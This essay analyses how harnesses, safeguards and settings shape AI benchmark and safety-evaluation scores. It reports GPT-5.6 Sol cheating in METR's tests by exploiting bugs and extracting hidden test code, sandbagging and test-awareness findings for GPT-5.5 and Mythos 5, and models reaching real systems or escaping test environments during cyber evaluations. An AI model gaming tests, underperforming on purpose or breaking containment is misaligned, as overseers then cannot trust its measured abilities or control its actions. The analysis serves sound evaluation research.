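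The study is good evidence against large exaggerations but not against small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the test would flag a published score only if it was about 4 to 6 points too high. Those standard errors are probably too large for this comparison, because they are about what one would expect from drawing 198 questions at random, whereas Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198 questions. Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. This could be chance, or developers may have used slightly better settings.

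Epoch AI warns that the result may not apply to other benchmarks. Two evaluators have more trouble getting matching scores on agent tasks, because they have to use the same harness throughout, the same computer resources and the same revision of the tasks. If any of these differ, even an honestly reported score can be far from one measured independently.

IntuitionLabs reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 81.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in independent runs by Vals AI, about 8 to 10 points below Google's own figures. IntuitionLabs got the Vals AI score through a benchmark-tracking site. Without both configurations, readers can't tell whether Google exaggerated or Vals AI used a less suitable setup.

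Evaluators' scores can agree closely when their setups match. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic and the leaderboard both ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, and their scores differed by half a point. Fable 5's scores differed by 2.5 points, which Anthropic considers within the noise.

Anthropic also investigated a mismatch on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks involving office and web applications. Its score for Claude Opus 4.8 was 79.9%, against 76.2% on the leaderboard. In 11 of the leaderboard's 324 attempts, the harness recorded no activity by the agent, and the leaderboard counted these as failures. Excluding them raises the leaderboard score to about 78.9% and reduces the gap from 3.7 points to about 1.

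Other choices change the task itself. OfficeQA asks questions about old US Treasury documents. On its harder part, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the documents as extracted text and reported a score of 67.1%. Databricks, which developed the benchmark, gave documents as images to Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, and reported 57.9%. The safeguards may account for some of the gap, but Anthropic says that all models score substantially lower when they have to read the original files.

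## Safety evaluations: which version of the model was tested, and how

A weak harness lowers a model's score, which hurts the developer when it advertises the model against rivals but can help it in a safety evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and a model that crosses one may need stronger safeguards or a restricted release. A developer that tests its model with poor tools or a small budget may get a score below the threshold and avoid these measures.

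The margin between a model's score and a safety threshold can be small, as it was for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Mythos 5 exceeded the threshold on every task except Novel Compiler, where it scored 85.3% against a threshold of 90%. Changes of harness have moved other coding scores by far more than 4.7 points, so this result alone was weak evidence that the model lacked dangerous ability. Anthropic no longer uses the tasks to decide whether a model has crossed its risk threshold.

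A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". Developers have an incentive to under-test, but that isn't evidence that they do, and both companies have restricted models after strong results.

### A harness for each kind of claim

OpenAI distinguishes three claims that a safety evaluation might support, and each needs a different harness.

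| Claim | Suitable harness | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | The strongest credible prompts, tools and budget for that model | Too little effort, which makes the model look safer than it is |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest attack that the expected adversary could mount | Trying only simple prompts |
| One model is more capable than another | One shared harness, or a standard set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | Tuning the harness for one of the models |

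The first claim depends heavily on the token budget. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. In similar tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction, so a harness without it would have understated the danger.

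A low success rate can also be misleading, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $200 per attempt costs about $4,000 per success, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting this cost where evaluators can measure repeated attempts.

A test of whether safeguards resist experts should include the custom attack software that experts would build, but OpenAI warns that an unrealistically large budget can overstate the risk. A safeguard test also can't replace a capability test, because a model may refuse tasks it could complete.

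Harness effects may be smaller in some other safety tests. Starace found gaps of up to 28 points on general research questions, but cites a study by Gringras (2026) that tested six leading models on safety benchmarks and found only small harness effects when the question format stayed the same.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and got three very different results (METR, 2026). METR estimates how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

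GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, and its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

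| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | – |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 12 attempts at very long tasks, solving 4 honestly, cheating on 6 and failing 2. Its success rate is 33% (4/12) if cheating counts as failure, 67% (4/6) if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 83% (10/12) if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is shorter than these tasks in the first case and longer in the other two.

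METR called none of its three figures robust, and each has a different weakness. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than 800 times the lower end. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

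Counting cheating as failure is cautious when comparing useful skill, but it is the least cautious choice for a safety threshold because it produces the lowest estimate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol posed no new concern.

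This problem was much smaller in an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for that model was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 when METR stopped crediting successes that came from cheating. The estimate fell by a factor of about two, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. NIST explains that agents that can run code or use the internet have many more unintended ways to complete a task.

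METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how much a model cheats, so a clearer instruction might change the time horizon even if the model's ability stays the same.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because METR couldn't settle this from its own measurement, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on evidence from OpenAI itself.

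OpenAI gave METR unusually good access: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. METR doesn't say in its summary which version it used to measure the three time horizons. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

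### When one score measures two models

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Only a small group of approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5, but it has additional classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Through the main programming interface, Anthropic blocks the request unless the customer has turned on this fallback. An evaluator's choice of interface can therefore determine whether Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request or no model does.

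*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, published two scores for Fable 5 on the science test GPQA Diamond. With Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

If the classifiers flag a share f of the questions, the combined score is

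(1 − f)a + fb

where a is Fable's accuracy on the questions it answers and b is Opus's accuracy on the rest. Counting refusals as failures removes fb, so fb is 37.6 points. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. Since neither model can score above 100%, f must be between 37.6% and 44.4%, and Fable must have got at least 89% of its own questions right. The 55.56% thus shows how often Anthropic blocks science questions, not how well the model knows science.

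The score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its own index, mostly science questions, but on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work. For the successor, Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This figure can't be compared directly with the 8% of tasks, because a flagged task may contain many tokens or few. Anthropic uses a third unit, reporting that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions.

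Agent tasks are harder to separate by model, since the model can change halfway through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. It passed 17.6% of the tasks on which Opus took over, and 22.0% overall. These scores imply that Opus took over on about 15% of tasks, but the article says Fable refused about 35%, so the two figures probably measure different things. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who kept only the answers would have missed it.

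A safeguard that users can't see would be worse. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes an early version of Anthropic's report, which described measures to make Fable less effective at developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but an outsider testing whether Fable could automate AI research might have encountered them constantly and mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability. Within days, Anthropic replaced them with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

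Evaluators with access to Mythos 5 can test the same weights as Fable without the extra classifiers, so The Batch goes too far in concluding that Anthropic's safeguards have made direct measurement of Fable impossible. The article is right that a score measured with safeguards can change when the safeguards do. Fable 5.1, for example, allows some searches for software vulnerabilities that Anthropic previously blocked, so a later score could rise because the classifiers flag less.

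### What a system card needs to state

Anthropic's system card, or technical report, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers several variants and generally identifies the one used in each test.

| Evaluation | Variant tested |
|---|---|
| Expert trials on chemical and biological weapons, and automated tests on known biological weapons | Mainly an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 |
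| Cyber capabilities | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| METR's tests of automated AI research | A pre-release version of Mythos 5 |

Testing the helpful-only version reduces the risk that refusals will hide an ability, but it isn't the model Anthropic released. Anthropic expects the two versions to have similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly. It could check this by running both on the tests that don't provoke refusals.

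The card reports no cyber scores for Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifiers flagged its cyber tests so consistently that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 scores are the right ones for judging what the weights could do if someone stole them or got past the safeguards. Judging what an ordinary Fable customer can do requires the Opus 4.8 results and evidence on how well the classifiers resist attack.

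In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic also infers that Fable will be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. But Fable users sometimes get answers from a fallback model, Opus 4.8, according to the system card. The inference is still reasonable because Anthropic found similar levels of misbehaviour in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

Even a model without safeguards may deliberately do worse on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found signs in 52% of samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently elsewhere, so the result is only partly reassuring.

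Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 records of Mythos 5's dangerous-capability tests. Another Claude model graded them, and a researcher reviewed the nine it flagged most strongly. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but went ahead. In two, it said it intended not to try too hard at a harmful part of the task. Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions. The numbers support that view, although the grader could judge only what the model wrote.

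To interpret a safety score, a reader needs to know the checkpoint, whether its training included refusals, and which safeguards were active. The card should also explain whether a flagged request led to a refusal, a different model or a restricted answer, how often this happened in each test, and how the evaluators scored it. An average across all customer traffic is a poor substitute for these per-test figures, as the GPQA Diamond result shows.

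### Test environments connected to real systems

Testing without safeguards also makes the test environment's isolation more important. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's environment was connected by mistake. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions, but they had their usual safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions.

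The evaluator was Irregular, a security-testing company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same fault as Anthropic's, according to ComplexDiscovery. These cases differ from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment meant to contain them.

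The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, about three months before the review. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The written instructions did not help either, because they described the environment Anthropic believed it was using.

A commentary in SC Media argues that evaluators should keep a dated record of every run, listing the harness version, the actual network access, the intended targets, and the model and safeguards used. When someone discovers a fault, the evaluator could then identify every run that used the faulty configuration, including runs for other customers. Without these records, staff have to work out which runs were affected from logs that may no longer exist. The records would also help evaluators decide which scores to withdraw,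 since a model that can reach the internet may not be solving the task as intended.

Less dramatic faults can also distort a safety assessment. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up AI training code, and it discovered that past runs had used whatever type of processor was available, which affected the measured speed. It reran the recent models on one fixed type, averaging about 30 trials for each. Claude Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times, the figure in its system card, to 61 times, and Mythos 5 reached 70 times. That is a 14% improvement on the same processor, but compared with the old figure it would have appeared to be 64%, which could have suggested that AI progress was accelerating.

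## Ways to make scores checkable by outsiders

Evaluators can make scores easier to check by running models in the same harness, publishing their settings, or testing on tasks that developers haven't seen. Regulators and evaluators working inside a company can also examine records that stay private. Each of these methods addresses a different source of error.

### One harness for every model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that a test comparing models should keep everything around the model the same. Each benchmark would have its own tasks and its own set of tools for the agent. A shared framework would control how the harness describes those tools, stores the conversation, parses the model's replies and connects to the test environment. Companies could still build any harness they liked for their products.

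This would remove some large accidental differences. Zhu and colleagues compare the prompts of two harnesses for tool use. One is about 200 words long and only sets the output format, while the other is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. Someone who reports both results as the model's skill with tools is partly reporting the effect of the prompts.

The framework would also keep the test environment fixed. BrowseComp, a test of web research, originally used the live internet. Researchers who saved copies of the pages and repeated the evaluation found that many answers had changed or become inaccessible. Saved copies give every model the same evidence, though they make the test less like ordinary browsing.

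Zhu and colleagues compare their proposal to the testing of graphics chips, where testers use the same computer, driver version and workload for every chip and don't compare scores across driver generations. The analogy supports their suggestion to give the shared harness a version number. But rival chipmakers write their own drivers, so a test of Nvidia against AMD can't use the same driver for both. Similarly, a shared harness may suit some language models better than others.

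Differences between providers also limit how uniform a harness can be. OpenAI's interface rejects one type of tool parameter that Google's accepts. An evaluator can restrict every model to tool definitions that all providers allow, or write separate definitions for different providers and give up some uniformity.

Even a locked-harness comparison needs a list of exceptions. Artificial Analysis says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it tests all models under identical conditions, but it uses a developer's recommended temperature where there is one. In GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, every model gets the full extracted text, and models that accept images also get images of the pages. Some providers limit the number of images per request, so their models get several pages combined into one image. These adjustments are sensible, and Artificial Analysis discloses them.

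A locked-harness comparison requires few resources, but the models may rank differently in another harness. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that LangChain, a maker of agent software, tuned for one model; another model scored lower in it. They also object that a locked harness hides real improvements in harness design, which matter to people choosing a product.

### Two harnesses or a full grid

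Reporting two labelled scores for each model gives readers some of this missing information. ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra in both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, and the difference between the scores showed how heavily the model's result depended on memory features.

The 12 Astra runs tested one model on one benchmark, using two harnesses at six effort levels, and cost about $358,500. The two runs at maximum effort cost about $43,400, so an evaluator that chose one effort level in advance could report scores from both harnesses for roughly an eighth of the price, but it would miss how differently effort affected the two scores.

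The labels have to stay attached to the scores, and ARC Prize's later summary list omitted them. The Provider Adapter harness also differs somewhat between models if it uses each developer's own memory features.

A factorial comparison avoids this by running every model in the same set of harnesses. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, computing environment, grading script, API settings and stopping rules. The harnesses must differ in a way that could plausibly matter, such as how they compress the conversation or report errors, because comparing two copies of one harness under different names would make the harness effect look negligible.

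The number of runs in a factorial comparison is the number of models times harnesses times repeats. If a second model cost as much as Astra at maximum effort, a two-by-two comparison on ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $87,000, and repeating it once would double that. Coding tests can be far cheaper. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of their three-by-three experiment on 100 SWE-bench tasks at $215.79. Cost is therefore a good reason to avoid factorial comparisons on only some benchmarks.

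Running each combination of model and harness more than once is worth the expense. With one overall score per combination, an evaluator can't tell whether a harness suits one model better or the model was lucky in that run. Results on individual tasks help, but they don't show how much the same model's results would vary on a second attempt.

Zhang and colleagues ask evaluators to report how often models change places between harnesses, as well as several measures of variance. One of these, partial eta squared, is easy to misread:

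η² = interaction / (interaction + error)

Here, "interaction" and "error" are sums of squared differences. Interaction measures how much a harness's effect depends on the model, and error measures variation between repeated runs. In the experiment's published run-level scores, these sums are 32.6 and 3.0, which gives a partial eta squared of 0.92. But interaction accounts for only about 10% of the variance among the average scores. Partial eta squared is high because it leaves out the main effects of model and harness, and because repeated runs on the same 100 tasks gave very similar scores. It shows that the interaction is larger than the noise between runs, not that it is the main reason scores differ.

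Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure tends to be too high in small experiments and that a large value doesn't guarantee a change in ranking. The full grid of scores would be more useful to most readers. It also lets them leave out a harness they consider unreasonable and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### A disclosure card, filled in

An evaluator that can't afford extra runs can still publish its settings. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" with seven groups of fields. The table below applies the card to Artificial Analysis's (2026) announcement on 4 September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 85 rating points above GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase.

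AA-Briefcase gives agents business projects with thousands of source files and grades the documents they produce. The entries come from the description Artificial Analysis had published by November 2026.

| Group | What the card covers | Settings for AA-Briefcase | Not given in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Computing environment, file and network access, time and step limits, program that starts the evaluation | Isolated Linux container, read-only source files, no internet, 500 turns, 20 minutes per command | Time limit for a whole task |
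| Tools | Tools and their descriptions, selection rules, error messages, errors that trigger a retry, whether the model sees each tool | Code execution, submitting work, giving up, and viewing images for models that can | Format of error messages |
| Context | Length limit, order, compression, retrieval, memory, caching | Each task starts without the model's earlier submissions | Length limit, compression and retrieval |
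| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping, retries, escalation, delegation, rollback | Stops when the agent submits, gives up or reaches 500 turns; up to 30 retries after API failures | Delegation and rollback |
| Observability | Logs, saved states, whether anyone can audit failures | None | Which logs exist and who can see them |
| Verification | Parsing, checks on output, self-checking, detection of unusual behaviour | Harness checks that submitted files exist | Parsing rules and any self-checking |
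| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, human approval | Ordinary user account with administrator rights available; no human involvement during the task | Handling of secrets |

The missing context settings matter most because they can change a score a lot, as the Astra results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Artificial Analysis publishes the code for Stirrup, the harness used here, so outsiders may be able to find some of these settings there. But if a harness has adjustable settings, its code doesn't show which ones an evaluator chose for a particular run.

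The description also doesn't exactly match the September result. Later that month, Artificial Analysis changed the models that judge the analysis and presentation of the agents' documents, and then changed the formula for calculating ratings. It says the new formula largely preserved the order of the models, but readers still can't reconstruct the September rating from the later description. Evaluators should therefore save a dated card with each score instead of overwriting a single page.

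Even a complete card would leave out important parts of the configuration, because it has no fields for the model version, reasoning effort, safeguards, number of attempts or choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues separately report the task sample and output limit for their experiment, but they ran the models in their default configurations and don't list the effort levels.

Effort level alone can change a score greatly. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 5.5's overall index score varies by 23 points between low and maximum effort. The cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. If harness cards omit the effort level, two evaluators could publish identical cards and still report scores 23 points apart.

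Artificial Analysis supplies much of what the card omits. It says that each model attempts AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks once, and names the judges and their effort levels. It also publishes the formula that converts the rating into part of the overall index. From the current formula, readers can work out that an 85-point lead in the rating adds only about 0.6 points to a model's index score.

A card takes little effort to publish, but some fields cover product secrets that developers want to protect. A company could withhold the text of its prompt and still give its length and purpose, so readers would know that something was missing. A more serious limitation is that a company could try 20 harnesses and publish an accurate, complete card for only the best one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not prevent this. A field for the number of configurations tried would help, although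 outsiders would have to trust the company's answer.

The settings also don't explain why one harness does better. Zhang and colleagues suggest three measurements from the logs:

- how often an agent recovers within a given number of steps after an error
- how much of the relevant material remains in its context
- how many steps pass before it receives a correction.

These metrics could distinguish a harness that prevents mistakes from one that repairs them. The researchers didn't calculate the metrics for their own experiment, so it isn't clear how well they work.

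### Other reporting standards

Other standards cover some of the information missing from the harness card. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological risk evaluations, covers the model version tested, the elicitation, the grading and the comparison with human performance. It also requires developers to explain how a result bears on the risk, which makes it better suited to safety reports. The harness card is more detailed about agent software, so a developer publishing an agent-based safety test would need parts of both.

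The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has published a schema for recording results in a common machine-readable format. The schema makes it easier to spot scores produced with different settings among thousands of results, but it can't fill in settings that the original evaluator never reported. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks covers the process from choosing a test to analysing the results. It is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether developers, customers or regulators adopt it.

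### Private tests held by outsiders

Disclosing settings doesn't stop a model from learning the answers in training, so some evaluators keep their tasks or solutions private. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of held-out data in its overall index from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in September 2026. IT之家 reports that the weight rose to 60% in version 5, released in October. The weights listed on Artificial Analysis's own pages also add up to 60%.

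| Test | Weight in version 4.2 (%) | Weight in version 5 (%) | What is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15 | 15 | Test set |
| AA-Omniscience | 15 | 15 | Test set |
| CritPt | 10 | 10 | Solutions |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15 | Test set |
| AutomationBench | – | 5 | Test set |
| Total | 40 | 60 | |

The label for FrontierCode comes from Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, and the other entries come from the September announcement and the methodology page. CritPt offers weaker protection than the rest because a developer that has the questions could pay physicists to solve them.

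Companies can log the questions sent through their APIs, so even a test kept off the internet can reach the developers whose models take it. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, whose candidates can remember only a little of what they see. A model's first attempt may therefore be a fair test, but the developer could train its successor on the questions. Private tests need a supply of new tasks, and it would help if evaluators reported how often they had already sent the current ones to each developer.

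NIST's tests of face recognition software avoid much of this problem. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images it keeps private, often even after the evaluation. A similar test of a closed language model would require the developer to hand over its weights or let the evaluator run the test on computers that the developer couldn't monitor. Either would protect the questions better than a promise not to train on them, but would be much harder to arrange.

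IT之家 argues that private tests have already removed some inflated scores. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights, and the best models with released weights scored 32.

This is weak evidence that the earlier scores were inflated, because Version 5 also changed the mix of skills and some of the largest gaps are on public tests. On HLE-Diamond, a public set of difficult questions, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 68%. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. A better experiment would compare the same models on public and private tasks that the same people wrote to the same specification. If a model did unusually well only on the public tasks, contamination or tuning would be a more likely explanation.

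Outsiders can't inspect private tests for mistakes. OpenAI could find broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and their tests. Artificial Analysis had marked slow but correct programs as failures on one public coding test, so it raised the time limit from 60 to 300 seconds. With a private test, readers depend on the owner to notice such a problem and admit it.

Truong and colleagues discuss SEAL, Scale AI's set of private leaderboards, as an example of the trade-off between keeping test questions secret and letting outsiders check scores. Scale AI keeps its questions secret and can exclude models that may have seen them, but outside researchers can't repeat the tests, analyse individual errors or confirm that no model saw the questions. Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers, so its customers could have an advantage if that data resembles the test, even if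 nobody leaks a question.

Their solution is to keep the content private and publish the design, but they are inconsistent about scoring. They first define the decision rule and the method of combining scores as content, which should stay hidden, but later include scoring criteria in the published design. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules for marking answers and combining results but hide the answer keys. Developers could use some of this information to game the test, but readers can't tell what a score means without it.

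AA-Briefcase comes close to this compromise. Artificial Analysis publishes the harness, the rubric-grading prompt and a sample dataset, and keeps the main test set private. Outsiders can judge the sample's quality but can't confirm that the hidden tasks are equally good. An independent reviewer with access to the full set could check this without making the tasks public.

Replacing tests also makes progress harder to follow, because a higher score on a later version of an index could come from a better model or a change in the tests. Artificial Analysis lists eight versions of its index between June and November 2026. According to IT之家, the company introduced a separate Progress Index with version 5 to put models released since November 2022 on one scale. This separates tracking long-term progress from ranking current models, but the scale still depends on how the company links old tests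 to new ones.

### What laws and official codes require

Legal duties mostly concern severe risks, so they don't require a company to explain the harness behind an ordinary coding score. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, has the most detailed rules on evaluation settings. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

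The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains how they ran their risk evaluations, which tasks they used, how they scored them and how they elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also try to elicit as much of the model's ability as someone misusing it realistically could.

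These rules deal directly with weak harnesses in safety tests. But the full report goes to the regulator, and signatories have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to check a score that the public can't. Five samples can reveal a badly designed task or a parsing error, but they are too few to verify a success rate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers that release a new frontier model must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The act doesn't list the harness, token budget or number of attempts among the required details, so a company could probably comply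 without giving outsiders enough information to repeat a test.

New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The original wording still gives evaluators a useful standard for their records, which is whether someone else could repeat the test. Keeping such a record makes a score checkable only if outsiders can obtain the record.

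### Evaluators inside the company

None of the public remedies reliably reveals how many private checkpoints or configurations a company tried before choosing a result. The main advantage of embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company, is that they could find this out from its internal records.

Anthropic's September 2026 plan would give embedded evaluators employee-level access, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked a particular score. To check one, an evaluator would need the full list of runs, including abandoned ones, with their dates, model versions and settings. With access to only the finished model, an evaluator could repeat a test but not find out how the company selected the published score.

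An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but needed OpenAI's approval for its report. Under similar terms, an embedded evaluator might discover that a company had reported the best of 30 runs and be unable to say so. A company could protect its secrets and still agree in advance to let evaluators publish the number of runs, the rule for choosing among them and whether the published score followed that rule.
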